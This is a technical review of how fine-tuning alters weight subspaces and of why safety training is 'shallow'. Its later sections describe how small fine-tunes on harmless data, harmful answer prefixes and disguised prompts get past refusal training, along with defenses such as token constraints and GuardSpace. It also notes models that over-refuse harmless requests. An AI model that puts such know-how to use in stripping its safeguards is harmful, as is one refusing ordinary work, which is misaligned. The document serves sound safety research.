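The two models behaved differently on about 190 new pairs. The one trained on real preferences favored the better answer 65% of the time, and a second run with another random seed and sample of pairs reached 74%. The control was at chance, with 51%. Altaf then compared the 16 leading left singular vectors of the updates, for which unrelated subspaces would overlap by about 0.04:

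| Updates compared | Training pairs in common | Subspace overlap | Cosine of flattened updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two runs on real preferences | 16% | 0.28 | 0.084 |
| First real run and control | 100% | 0.27 | 0.040 |
| Second real run and control | 16% | not reported | 0.001 |

By subspace overlap, the control is almost as similar to the real run as a second real run is. This is probably because swapping two answers reverses the direction in which DPO pushes the model, and subspace overlap ignores sign. The cosine of the flattened updates takes sign into account and distinguishes the control from the real runs.

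Altaf warns that the shared training pairs complicate this comparison. The first and third rows mostly avoid this problem because both comparisons have 16% of pairs in common, yet the cosine falls from 0.084 to 0.001. There was only one control run, on one small model, and the difference in behavior was in ranking answers, not writing them.

The overlap did depend on the kind of text used in training. In SmolLM2-360M, two runs on the same kind of data overlapped by 0.34–0.51, whereas runs on different kinds, such as instructions and Python code, overlapped by 0.12–0.13. The difference was smaller in Qwen2.5-0.5B, where the overlap was 0.26–0.32 for the same kind of data and 0.20–0.22 for different kinds.

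## Evidence that rotation of singular vectors tracks behavior

The best evidence that singular vectors carry behavioral information comes from intruder dimensions, the leading singular vectors of a fine-tuned matrix that resemble no singular vector of the base matrix. Shuttleworth and colleagues found that these dimensions correlate with forgetting, then supported the link by editing them.

### Intruder dimensions

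Shuttleworth and colleagues compared LoRA with full fine-tuning, which trains every weight, on RoBERTa-base (a small text classifier) and LLaMA2-7B. LoRA produced intruder dimensions in LLaMA2-7B at ranks up to 256. Full fine-tuning produced almost none, even at cosine thresholds of 0.6–0.9. LoRA with a rank of 2,048 also produced almost none on mathematics data.

LoRA tends to produce intruders because it concentrates the update in a few directions. Suppose we add λvvᵀ to a 4,096×4,096 base matrix, where v is a random unit vector. The largest cosine between v and any of the base matrix's singular vectors is only about 0.06. If λ is well above the base matrix's largest singular value, the new leading singular vector is close to v, so it resembles none of the old ones.

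Higher learning rates also produced more intruder dimensions, while freezing A with all its singular values set to 1 and training only B sharply reduced their number. Shuttleworth and colleagues suggest that multiplying two trained matrices amplifies the differences between strong and weak directions.

Forgetting here means the rise in a model's loss on text like its pretraining data. Across RoBERTa runs with different learning rates and lengths, forgetting had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the number of intruders. In LLaMA2-7B, the correlation was 0.59. Accuracy on the new task had no significant correlation with intruders in either model. But a higher learning rate also makes the whole update larger, so these correlations alone don't show that intruders cause forgetting.

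The intervention is more informative. In each matrix, Shuttleworth and colleagues took the highest-ranking intruder and multiplied its singular value by a factor λ between 0 and 1, leaving everything else unchanged:

| Model and task | LoRA rank | λ | Change in task accuracy | Change in forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, duplicate questions | 8 | 0.7 | 0.0% | −33.2% |
| LLaMA2-7B, mathematics | 256 | 0.5 | +1.8% | −25.2% |
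| LLaMA2-7B, mathematics | 256 | 0.3 | −0.1% | −33.3% |
| LLaMA2-7B, mathematics | 16 | 0.3 | −15.0% | −46.5% |
| RoBERTa, sentence entailment | 1 | 0.1 | −18.7% | −13.3% |

Scaling the intruder dimensions down slightly recovered a good part of the lost language modeling ability and barely reduced the new skill. Scaling them down further at low ranks also removed much of the new skill, so the intruder dimensions contribute to that skill as well as to the forgetting.

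In a control experiment, scaling down a neighboring pretrained singular vector of similar strength increased forgetting. This shows that the benefit of scaling down an intruder doesn't come from weakening just any strong direction. But the control weakens something the model learned in pretraining, while scaling down an intruder weakens part of the fine-tuning update. Shrinking a different part of the update by the same amount would have been a better test of whether intruders are special.

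A model can have few intruders and still lose its old abilities. Full fine-tuning produced almost no intruders, yet it generally forgot more than LoRA, even when the RoBERTa models had nearly the same accuracy on the new task. Shuttleworth and colleagues recommend choosing the model with fewer intruders when two models perform equally well, but following that rule to choose between LoRA and full fine-tuning would often mean choosing the model that forgot more.

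The order reversed when RoBERTa was trained on six tasks in a row, with each LoRA update merged into the weights before the next task began. Intruders accumulated, and the LoRA models lost performance on earlier tasks faster than the fully fine-tuned model.

### The update strength at which intruders appear

Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *The Intruder Threshold*, predict how strong a LoRA update must be to create an intruder. They multiply a trained update by a strength s, so that s = 1 is the adapter as trained. For each matrix, the predicted critical strength is

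s* = θ̄ / (γσ₁(BA)),

where γ is LoRA's scaling factor and σ₁(BA) is the largest singular value of the product BA. The threshold θ̄ depends only on the base matrix. If p is the matrix's shorter dimension and c is the ratio of the shorter to the longer, then

g(z) = (1/p) Σᵢ z/(z² − σᵢ²),
D(z) = g(z) · [c·g(z) + (1 − c)/z],
θ̄ = 1/√D(z₀),

with z₀ slightly above the largest singular value σ₁.

To derive the formula, we add a single direction θuvᵀ to the base matrix. An exact equation gives the new singular values in terms of the overlaps of u and v with the base singular vectors. If u and v point in random directions, the overlaps average out, and the equation reduces to D(λ) = 1/θ² for a new singular value λ above the old spectrum. D falls steadily toward zero as λ grows. When θ is small, 1/θ² is larger than any value D takes above the old spectrum, so no new singular value appears there.

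For a large random square matrix with singular values from 0 to 2, the threshold θ̄ is 1. Adding a direction of strength 1.5 produces a singular value of 1.5 + 1/1.5 ≈ 2.17, just above the old maximum, but adding one of strength 0.9 produces no singular value above 2. In the simple example with λvvᵀ, the added direction had to be stronger than σ₁. Applying that rule here would give a threshold of 2, which is twice the correct value.

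The formula has no fitted parameters, but it requires choosing z₀, because D is infinite at σ₁. Varying z₀ between 0.01% and 3% above σ₁ changed θ̄ by a median factor of 2.2–2.4 in five of the models tested.

Xie and Alanwar tested the prediction on 18 adapters for seven models, scanning 9,840 matrix–adapter combinations at 25 strengths each. The predicted threshold was within a factor of two of the measured one in 82% of cases, but assigning every matrix its adapter's median measured threshold did slightly better, at 83%. The simple σ₁ rule scored only 71%, though it ranked the matrices slightly better, with a correlation of 0.72 against 0.66.

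Other results are better evidence for the theory. At s = 1, the formula separated matrices with intruders from those without, with an average AUC of 0.89 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Averaging two versions of the formula that treat isolated large singular values differently raised the share within a factor of two to 98%. Xie and Alanwar chose this combination after seeing their results, but it reached 99.7% on six adapters trained by other people.

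The theory also explains why full fine-tuning creates so few intruders. In Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, full fine-tuning spread the update over about 350–390 directions. The strongest component outside the leading base directions was typically less than 1% of the threshold.

Xie and Alanwar then built synthetic updates of equal Frobenius norm for about 24 Qwen matrices:

- A single random direction created intruders in every matrix, at the predicted strength.
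- Sixteen random directions created them only at about three times that strength.
- A direction aligned with the weaker base vectors produced a large new singular value at about the predicted strength, but never an intruder, because the promoted direction already existed in the base matrix.
- Updates aligned with the leading base vectors never produced intruders, however strong they were.

Intruder counts and subspace similarity would therefore give different results in the third case. Promoting a weak direction into the top k pushes another one out, which lowers similarity but leaves the intruder count at zero. In the fourth case, the output along the leading directions could change by any amount without affecting either measure.

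Forgetting began near the threshold. For 16 adapters, Xie and Alanwar increased s until perplexity on encyclopedia text exceeded 1.5 times its base value. The value of s at that point was 0.8–2.3 times the adapter's median measured threshold, and the two values had a rank correlation of 0.86 across adapters. Both are lower for adapters with larger updates, so update size alone could explain part of the correlation.

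To control for size, they strengthened either the layers predicted to be above threshold or those predicted to be below it, adding the same total Frobenius norm each time. In one Mistral-7B adapter, perplexity rose from 4.9 to 9,340 when they strengthened the first group and to 39 when they strengthened the second. The difference was much smaller in Qwen and Llama, where strengthening the first group did about 1.5 times as much damage. The two groups may also differ in how sensitive the model is to any change in them.

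In practice, overall strength seems to matter most. Capping each layer's strength according to its threshold cut the Mistral adapter's rise in perplexity from 4.71 to 1.77. A uniform reduction to the same average strength worked about as well, and halving the learning rate cut the rise to 1.12.

### Restoring old singular values and vectors

*RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* makes the broadest claim for rotation. It studies LLaMA-3.2-11B and Qwen-2.5-7B with all their weights trained, first by SFT and then by reinforcement learning, on a card game in which the model must combine four numbers to make 24. During training, the jack, queen and king each count as 10. In a second test, they count as 11, 12 and 13, to check whether the model can still do the arithmetic under a new rule.

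Accuracy under the new rule peaked early in SFT and then fell, while accuracy under the training rule kept rising. Reinforcement learning recovered some of the loss. In an earlier paper that also has Jin as first author, Llama's accuracy under the new rule fell from a peak of 17.5% to 9.0% after SFT, then rose to 15.4% after reinforcement learning. Qwen's fell from 19.7% to 17.1%, then returned to 19.7%.

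The later paper swapped parts of the SVD between checkpoints to find which part of the weights was responsible. Let W = UΣVᵀ be an earlier checkpoint and W′ = U′Σ′V′ᵀ a later one.

1. The first swap restores the old singular values and keeps the new vectors, giving U′ΣV′ᵀ. This had a negligible effect on accuracy under either rule.
2. The second swap restores the old singular vectors and keeps the new values, giving UΣ′Vᵀ. This changed accuracy much more.

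In one version of the second swap, Jin and colleagues put the SFT model's singular vectors into the model trained further by reinforcement learning. Llama's new-rule accuracy fell from 16.2% to 10.6%, while Qwen's fell only from 19.8% to 19.0%. On a test of 234 problems, the size that the later paper lists, these are losses of about 13 and two problems, so the Qwen result could easily be noise.

Both papers conclude that rotation matters far more than changes in singular values. But when the singular values hardly move, the second swap simply undoes the training. Because U and V are the old matrix's own vectors,

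‖UΣ′Vᵀ − W‖₂ = maxᵢ |σ′ᵢ − σᵢ|.

This difference was at most about 0.005 in the attention matrices that the papers plot, so restoring the old singular vectors gives back almost exactly the old matrix, and therefore the old behavior. Likewise, the first swap gives almost exactly the new matrix, so the new behavior stays.

The experiment rules out rescaling as the cause, but does not show that rotation of the *leading* vectors was responsible. The full swap reverses all rotation, including rotation among the weakest directions. Random noise also leaves singular values almost unchanged, so the two swaps would give the same result for a model damaged by noise.

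The partial swaps might seem to locate the effect. The later paper restored singular vectors in the first 5, 10, 15 and more layers, or at the top 64, 256, 512 and more ranks in all layers, until it had restored them all. After SFT:

| | LLaMA-3.2-11B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Restoring vectors sharply lowered training-rule accuracy | First 30 layers, or top 2,560 ranks | First 25 layers, or top 2,048 ranks |
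| Restoring vectors raised new-rule accuracy | First 10 and last 5 layers, or first 768 and last 1,024 ranks | Little change |

The paper infers that the ability to handle the new rule depends on both ends of the network and both ends of the spectrum. But the swaps are cumulative, so adding the last layers or ranks fully restores the old model, and a recovery at that point is expected no matter where the ability is located.

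Restoring the old singular vectors for only some ranks also creates a new problem, because they are generally not perpendicular to the new vectors that remain. For example, a tiny update turns the singular vectors of the matrix diag(1.01, 1.00) by 31.7°. Restoring only the first pair of vectors then gives a matrix with singular values of about 1.53 and 0.48, although all of them were close to 1 before and after the update. A partial swap can therefore do far more damage than the training it is meant to reverse, unless the combined vectors are made perpendicular again.

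Jin and colleagues report that restoring the top 20% of directions or the first 25% of layers recovered 70–80% of new-rule performance. This suggests that the leading directions matter for performance, but a fairer test would compare them with an equally large part of the update from elsewhere in the spectrum.

The principal angles in the two papers do not help either, because both papers compute them from all the singular vectors. For two unrelated k-dimensional subspaces of a large n-dimensional space, with k below n/2, the smallest angle is about 90° − 2 arcsin √(k/n). This is 30° for a 1,024×4,096 key matrix and 25° for a 14,336×4,096 feed-forward matrix, the dimensions Jin and colleagues give for Llama. The two papers plot one matrix of each type, and the angles range from about 25–30° to 90°.

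If the plots were correct, fine-tuning would have almost entirely replaced the original subspaces. This is implausible for matrices whose singular values hardly changed, which suggests an error in the comparison. Such an error would also explain why the curves for SFT and reinforcement learning coincide, even though Zhu and colleagues found much more rotation after SFT than after RLVR.

### Similarity and performance in Earth-observation models

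Turkoglu and colleagues measured subspace similarity alongside features and task performance, mostly in models for satellite images. They also examined Aurora, a pretrained weather model that its developers adapted to several forecasting tasks. Similarity in the attention matrices fell as the new task moved further from the original one. It was 0.992 after fine-tuning at the original resolution, 0.902 at a higher resolution, and 0.865 in a version for air pollution, which started from a closely related checkpoint.

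They also tested whether similarity in the weights reflects similarity in the activations. They fine-tuned five satellite-image models to detect marine pollution and passed the same images through each model before and after training. They computed centered kernel alignment (CKA), which measures how closely two models match in which image patches they represent similarly. Across the five models, CKA and subspace similarity had a correlation of 0.92.

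This is direct evidence that models with lower scores change more in what they compute. However, it comes from only five models, and among them, the larger a model's relative update, the lower its similarity, so update size might have predicted CKA just as well.

Similarity was a poor guide to performance on the new task. In the pollution test, SSL4EO-MAE had the highest similarity of the five models and the lowest score, 46.1%. CROMA had the lowest similarity and scored 63.6%. In a crop-classification test, the results were similarly mixed:

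| Model | Similarity, attention | Similarity, feed-forward | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CROMA | 0.12 | 0.07 | 85.6% |
| Presto | 0.72 | 0.76 | 70.0% |
| Tessera | 0.72 | 0.84 | 87.9% |

Presto's high score partly reflects insufficient training. When Turkoglu and colleagues raised its learning rate, accuracy improved steadily and similarity fell. (Its small width also inflates the score at k = 32.)

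Similarity to the pretrained weights can also stay high while performance declines. Turkoglu and colleagues trained DINOv3, a model for ordinary photographs, on an object-labeling task for 100 epochs. Its score fell from 78.0% at epoch 10 to 74.0% at epoch 100, when similarity was still 0.989.

### What a low score supports

A low score at a cutoff with a wide spectral gap proves that the update was large. Rearranging Wedin's theorem gives

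‖ΔW‖₂ ≥ (σₖ − σₖ₊₁) · sin θ / (1 + sin θ),

where θ is the largest principal angle on either side. If subspace similarity is 0.5, then sin θ is at least 0.71 and the update's spectral norm is at least 41% of the gap. When the gap is tiny, so is the bound, and a low score may mean little.

Even a large rotation need not change behavior. Jin and colleagues point out that if one linear map feeds directly into another, we can rotate the output of the first and reverse the rotation in the second. Both matrices' singular vectors rotate, but the combined map stays the same. In a transformer, this is possible for the value and output matrices of an attention head. Jin and colleagues suggest this is one reason training rotates singular vectors instead of changing singular values, but rotations that cancel out can't explain why accuracy changed.

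There is no obvious reason for ordinary fine-tuning to produce rotations that cancel this precisely. So if a similarity score is well below what random noise of the same size would produce, that is good evidence that training reorganized the matrix, and fair evidence that the model now computes something different. The score doesn't show whether the change is good or bad.

Behavior can change substantially while the leading singular subspaces barely rotate, so a small rotation does not rule out an important change. In an additional experiment in *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*, the leading right singular subspaces turned by less than 1° during ordinary SFT on the card game, at every reported cutoff up to k = 384. This implies a similarity above 0.99, whether the figure is the largest angle or the average. Yet between checkpoints 100 and 1,200, accuracy under the training rule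 rose from 24.8% to 76.1%, and accuracy under the new rule fell from 16.2% to 4.7%.

The paper then repeated the training while preventing the leading directions from rotating. The reported angle was zero at every cutoff up to k = 256. Accuracy under the training rule still rose to 75.7%, and accuracy under the new rule fell from 15.4% to 7.7%. At the last checkpoint, the model trained with this constraint solved about seven more of the 234 new-rule problems than the model trained without it.

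## Shallow safety training: in output tokens, in weights and in activations

Safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, and researchers often call its effect shallow. They use the word for three different properties, each of which needs its own evidence:

| Meaning | Claim | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Token depth | Training changes next-token probabilities mainly at the start of an answer | A divergence between the two models that is large at the first positions and small later |
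| Weight footprint | The behavior depends on few parameters, or few directions in the weights | A small or low-rank change that is enough to create or remove the behavior |
| Activation effect | Training changes the activations mainly for certain inputs, or along few directions | Activations before and after training, compared on harmful and harmless inputs |

*Beyond Safe Data* (2026) conflates the three, citing the first few tokens, a small fraction of neurons and a single direction in the activations as explanations of the same fragility. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) is more careful. It accepts localized refusal components as evidence that some refusal behavior is modular, but not as evidence that safety as a whole is a filter added at the end.

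### Divergence token by token

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) introduced the term "shallow safety alignment" in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They paired 330 harmful instructions with harmful answers from a jailbroken model. At each position in an answer, they gave the preceding text to a base model and its safety-trained version, then computed the KL divergence between their next-token distributions. For both Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, the divergence was much higher at the first few tokens than at later ones. So once a harmful answer is under way, the safety-trained model predicts its continuation much as the base model does.

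A second experiment shows why such a limited change can be enough. When Qi and colleagues began the base models' answers with refusal words such as "I cannot", the share of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2–16% for Llama-2-7B and from 85.4% to 1–14% for Gemma-7B, depending on the words. Base models can already continue a refusal, so training only has to make them start one. The safety-trained versions opened with one of a few stock phrases for about 96% of the instructions.

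Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, give a mathematical reason why training stops there. If the base model already gives each later token of a refusal a probability above 1 − ε, the derivative of the next-token probabilities with respect to the logits has a Frobenius norm below √(2ε). When ε is tiny, the later tokens therefore contribute almost nothing to the weight update under either SFT or DPO.

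However, the bound is uninformative at realistic probabilities. In Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the next-token probability rose sharply after the first positions, but Lyu and colleagues note that values around 0.5 count as high in open-ended text. With ε = 0.5, the bound is 1, while the norm cannot exceed 0.5. The measurements support the direction of the proposed effect, but the theorem does not show how strong it is.

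### Two remedies

The first remedy changes the training data. Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat further on 256 harmful requests paired with answers that ended in a refusal. In half the cases, up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer came before the refusal, so the model learned to refuse even after it had begun a harmful answer. The training data also included ordinary instructions paired with the model's own earlier answers, which helped preserve its other behavior.

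Divergence from the base model rose at later token positions, as intended. When an answer already began with five harmful tokens, the share of harmful completions fell from 42.1% to 2.8%, and with 40 such tokens, it fell from 57.0% to 4.5%. The model's win rate against a reference model on ordinary instructions fell from 51.8% to 49.5%.

The second remedy protects the first tokens during later fine-tuning. It multiplies the usual gradient at position t by

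wₜ = 2 / (1 + exp(−βₜΔₜ)),

where Δₜ is the log-probability that the original safety-trained model gives to the training token, minus the log-probability under the current model. At the start, Δₜ = 0 and wₜ = 1, as in ordinary SFT. As the current model makes the token more probable, wₜ shrinks, and it shrinks faster for larger βₜ. After a tenfold rise in probability, about 2% of the gradient remains if βₜ = 2, compared with 89% if βₜ = 0.1. Qi and colleagues used 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest.

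After fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, Llama-2-7B-Chat gave harmful answers to 88.9% of test requests with ordinary SFT and to 4.6% with a graded constraint that protects the first five tokens more strongly than later ones. With a constraint strength of 0.1 at every position, the rate was still 86.2%. A strength of 2 at every position kept the model safe but left it barely able to learn. Its accuracy on GSM8K fell to 2.1%, compared with 37.4% for the graded constraint and 41.7% for ordinary SFT. Most of the reduction in harmful answers therefore comes from the strong protection of the first five tokens.

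On harmless data, most of the benefit comes from learning-rate warmup, which is simpler than the constraint. Fine-tuning on dialogue summaries raised the rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 23.4%. Increasing the learning rate gradually over the first ten steps, without the constraint, limited the rate to 3.8%. The constraint without warmup left it at 23.1%, and the two together gave 3.2%.

### What later work confirmed and revised

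*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reports the same downward curve in Llama-3.1-8B, with a divergence of about 1.8 at the first positions and 0.5 at later ones. If the divergence held steady at 0.5 after the first five tokens of a 100-token answer, the last 95 tokens would add up to about 47, against 9 for the first five. Post-training, including safety training, changed this model's early tokens most strongly, but most of the total divergence could still come from later ones.

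Bach and colleagues also tested whether late divergence matters. While the model generated text, they penalized tokens that the base model preferred more than the safety-trained one did. Divergence stayed between 6 and 10, and harmful completions after a harmful opening fell from 47.5% to 0.2%. MMLU accuracy fell only from 68.0% to 66.8%. Training a similar penalty into the weights gave less consistent results. Under a harder version of the test, the rate of harmful completions fell from 90.1% to 14.8% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but only from 85.9% to 44.3% for Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct.

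A small set of output tokens can also have a large effect on safety. In *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) identified the 50 tokens, such as "I", "cannot" and "but", whose probability safety training raised most on harmful requests. Boosting these tokens in Qwen2.5-7B cut harmful answers from 33.5% to 0.5%, while boosting 50 random tokens had almost no effect. Suppressing the 50 tokens raised the rate only to 41.5%, so the model had other ways to avoid harmful answers. The test used only harmful requests, so it didn't measure whether boosting also made the model refuse harmless ones.

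Qi and colleagues' early-token constraint did not work reliably on newer models. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on math problems mixed with 10% harmful examples. On one set of harmful requests, the model gave harmful answers 61.3% of the time with the constraint, compared with 81.5% after ordinary SFT and 1.0% with Wang and colleagues' own method, which protects the 50 tokens at every position. With the constraint, the rate on Gemma-2-9B was lower, at 26.5%. These runs used LoRA and a different data mixture, so the weaker protection may not be due to the newer models.

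Safety training can also produce deeper changes from the outset. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), a staged curriculum raised the average suppression of harmful tokens at positions 20–100 from 3.3 to 9.0 in log-probability. In *SAVeR²* (2026), which trains models to reason about safety, the divergence stays high throughout answers to safety prompts and low on general prompts. In *ShallowDefend* (2026), the divergence is spread over a written assessment of the request, peaks near the decision to answer or refuse, and then fades. Shallow token depth is therefore a common result of standard training recipes, but other recipes avoid it.

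### How much of the weights safety needs

*How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej et al., 2024) cites earlier research finding that safety behavior can depend on as little as 3% of a model's parameters. Relatedly, *TRACE* (2026) reports that a low-rank (LoRA) update can restore a model's safety even after full-parameter fine-tuning.

Fine-tuning can make a large change even when a small one would produce the same behavior. Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, trained reasoning models to refuse harmful requests. They measured the update's stable rank, ‖ΔW‖²_F/‖ΔW‖²₂, which counts its directions, giving more weight to the strong ones. When they trained all the weights of a 14-billion-parameter model, the stable rank was about 40–100 in most layers. That is far above 1, the value for an update with a single direction, but far below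 the value of about 1,000 for a 4,096×4,096 matrix of noise.

Rank-1 LoRA, applied only to the feed-forward matrices, made the model about as safe and preserved its reasoning better. Two updates can thus produce similar refusal rates while changing the weights very differently, including in rank. A high-rank update therefore doesn't show that the behavior needed all those directions.

A small change can also be spread widely through a model. Yang and colleagues used DPO to make four language models less toxic. The vectors that feed-forward neurons write to the shared activations had a cosine similarity of 0.99 with their original versions, yet the average toxicity score fell by half or more in all four models (for Llama-3.1-8B, from 0.496 to 0.241). The neurons most associated with toxicity accounted for only 2.5–24% of the reduction. The rest came from small activation shifts across all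 the feed-forward neurons, about half of which moved toward toxicity and half away from it. The weight changes were also larger than they sound, since a cosine of 0.99 allows a perpendicular change of 14%.

### A safety update that acts mainly on unsafe inputs

In *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) give the most detailed account of how a safety update works. They trained a three-million-parameter transformer on an artificial language in which each prompt combined an operation with the text to apply it to. Some combinations counted as unsafe, much as "design a bomb" is unsafe but "design a bicycle" is not. Safety training taught the model to respond to unsafe prompts with a null token, which stood in for a refusal. The model did this almost perfectly and still followed safe instructions.

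The analysis focuses on ΔW, the change in the first feed-forward matrix of a block, and explains the new behavior in four steps:

1. **The update responds to unsafe prompts.** For each leading input direction vᵢ of ΔW, Jain and colleagues computed σᵢvᵢᵀx, where x is the activation entering the matrix. The values were much larger for unsafe prompts and close to zero for safe ones.
2. **It writes in directions that the old matrix barely uses.** They kept the old matrix's output directions that held 99% of its energy. The output directions of ΔW lay largely outside this space.
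3. **Unsafe prompts separate from safe ones.** Their activations gain a component that the old matrix could hardly produce, so they form a cluster of their own. After training, a single direction accounted for 62% of the spread of the unsafe activations, compared with 12% for the safe ones.
4. **The model treats the two clusters differently.** Moving the weights further along ΔW, beyond the point where training stopped, strengthened refusal and preserved performance on safe prompts.

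A 3×2 matrix shows how this can work. Let W have rows (2, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0), so its third output is always zero. Suppose that safe prompts activate input 1 and unsafe prompts activate input 2. Changing the last row to (0, 1) leaves the output for input 1 at (2, 0, 0), but changes the output for input 2 from (0, 1, 0) to (0, 1, 1). A later layer can now use the third output as a signal to refuse. Subspace similarity with k = 1 is still exactly 1 for both the left and right singular subspaces, because the top singular vectors have not changed.

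Part of the second step follows from the matrix's shape. It maps 192 inputs to 768 outputs, so it can use at most 192 independent output directions. A random unit vector would typically have a component of at least √(576/768) ≈ 0.87 outside them. The more informative comparison is with ordinary instruction training, whose updates had a smaller component outside the old output space. This difference may arise as much because ordinary training reuses existing directions as because safety training avoids them.

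Jain and colleagues found similar clusters in the chat versions of Llama-2 and Llama-3. They also found that, in the artificial language, disguised unsafe prompts that got past the training had activations much like those of safe prompts, and ΔW barely affected these activations. An update can therefore have a large effect on the prompts it was trained for and almost none on others with the same harmful content.

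### The input side

A safety update that avoids the leading output directions can still rotate the leading subspaces if it responds to leading input directions, which unsafe prompts may well activate.

Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, trained full-size instruction-following models to refuse, using either LoRA or full fine-tuning. For each matrix, they took the largest cosine between the top eight input directions of ΔW and the top eight of W, then compared the highest values in each model. These were typically below 0.1 for LoRA and above 0.4 for full fine-tuning. Unrelated directions selected the same way would give about 0.06, so LoRA hardly favored the leading input directions of W, while full fine-tuning clearly did.

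The LoRA updates were nonetheless larger than the full ones in most layers, and they reduced harmful answers. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the rate of harmful answers to one set of adversarial requests fell from 18.3% to 0.45%, while MMLU accuracy slipped from 54.5% to 53.5%. Full training on the same refusals cut harmful answers to 0.05% but lowered MMLU accuracy to 9.3%, and the fully trained models often refused harmless requests. Compared with full training, LoRA also shifted the activations less on harmless prompts and more on adversarial ones, which agrees with the pattern in the artificial language.

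Mou and colleagues conclude that LoRA puts safety in a subspace separate from the model's existing abilities. Eight directions are too few to establish this, since the base matrix has thousands of others that may carry those abilities. A low cosine does imply that the leading → weaker block is small for those eight directions. Subspace similarity at a small k would barely detect a safety update that had both this small block and the output pattern that Jain and colleagues found. But the evidence for these two properties comes from different models and training methods, so it does not show that any one safety update has both.

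### From shallow tokens to small weight changes

Yang and colleagues cite the token measurements of Qi and colleagues among their evidence that safety training makes subtle, targeted weight changes. This inference does not follow, because a model uses the same weights at every position. Consider an update ΔW = λuvᵀ, where u and v are unit vectors. At position t, it changes the matrix's output by λu(vᵀxₜ), so its direct effect depends on how much of the activation xₜ lies along v:

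- If only activations at the start of an answer have a component along v, the direct effect is confined to the start, however large λ is. A large enough λ would also make this route one of the strongest in the matrix and lower the subspace similarity. Such an update would be shallow in tokens but easy to see in the weights.
- If v is present at every position, even a small update of rank 1 can shift the probabilities throughout the answer.

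Weights can even change almost completely without affecting any token, as the reordering of hidden units showed.

Token depth could still plausibly affect the rank of the weight update. The gradient for a weight matrix is a sum of rank-1 terms gₜxₜᵀ, one for each token position t, where xₜ is the matrix's input and gₜ is the gradient of the loss with respect to its output. If the loss comes mainly from the first few answer tokens, and refusals begin in similar ways, many of these terms may point in similar directions and add up to an update of low effective rank.

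Attention weakens this link, because gradients from the loss on the first answer token also flow back through the prompt tokens, which differ between requests. The stable ranks of 40–100 that Xue and Mirzasoleiman measured are consistent with this, since training on stock refusals used far fewer directions than noise would, but many more than the behavior required.

A direct test would compare two copies of Llama-2-7B-Chat, one trained further on ordinary refusals and the other on refusals that follow a harmful opening, with updates of equal size. If only the second model's divergence extended deep into the answer, but both updates had similar ranks and left the leading subspaces equally intact, an auditor could infer little about the weights from token depth.

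## Loss of safety after further fine-tuning and what weight subspaces show of it

A hundred harmless examples can remove most of a model's refusals. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, trained two instruction-following models further on Alpaca's ordinary instructions, which included no harmful content and no refusals. They then measured the attack success rate on a set of harmful requests and accuracy on MMLU:

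| Further training | Llama-3.1-8B: attack success | Llama-3.1-8B: MMLU | Qwen2.5-7B: attack success | Qwen2.5-7B: MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2% | 68.6% | 7.3% | 74.3% |
| 100 examples, all weights | 75.4% | 55.0% | 63.6% | 69.7% |
| 100 examples, LoRA | 2.4% | 68.2% | 4.5% | 74.2% |
| 5,000 examples, all weights | 71.2% | 28.0% | 57.9% | 50.6% |
| 5,000 examples, LoRA | 44.8% | 65.3% | 9.1% | 71.7% |

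Guo and colleagues describe the loss of general ability as mild compared with the loss of safety. That description fits Qwen after 100 examples, but Llama lost nearly a third of its margin over random guessing on MMLU.

Extra safety training beforehand did not prevent the collapse. After training on about 10,000 refusals, the attack success rate on Llama was 0%, but fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples raised it to 59.6%. Fine-tuning on just ten safety examples brought it back to 0%.

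These checkpoints would suit a direct test of subspace similarity. Similarity to the safe model would track safety if it fell when refusals disappeared and rose when they returned, but not if it stayed near 1 throughout or fell with every round of training. Guo and colleagues report neither similarity nor the size of the updates. None of the other studies of lost safety described below reports top-k similarity between the weights before and after training together with refusal or harmfulness rates. These studies do provide evidence on whether safety occupies a subspace of its own and on how training damages it.

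### Defenses that protect a subspace

If safety sits in a stable, low-dimensional part of the weights, developers could preserve it by keeping later updates out of that part. Several defenses rest on this idea, but they define the "safety subspace" differently:

- Safe LoRA, as *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) describes it, uses the weight difference between an aligned model and its base. It projects a new update onto this subspace if the original and projected updates are too dissimilar.
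- *LSSF* (2026) combines a model's weights with low-rank "safety principal components" and reports that these maintained safety across various kinds of fine-tuning.
- *When Safety Geometry Collapses* (2026), which studies models that screen prompts for harm, builds the subspace from activations on harmful and harmless inputs.

None of these is the leading subspace of the weight matrix W itself.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation*, report some of the strongest results, with a method called GuardSpace. It works in three steps:

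1. Run harmful prompts through the safe model, collect the inputs to each matrix as the columns of X, and compute C = XXᵀ.
2. Take the SVD of WC instead of W, so that the strong components are those that matter most on harmful prompts. Freeze these and build the trainable LoRA matrices B and A from the 128 weakest components.
3. Multiply the product BA by a projector P onto the input directions that the harmful prompts do not activate. Then PX = 0, so training cannot change the matrix's output on those prompts.

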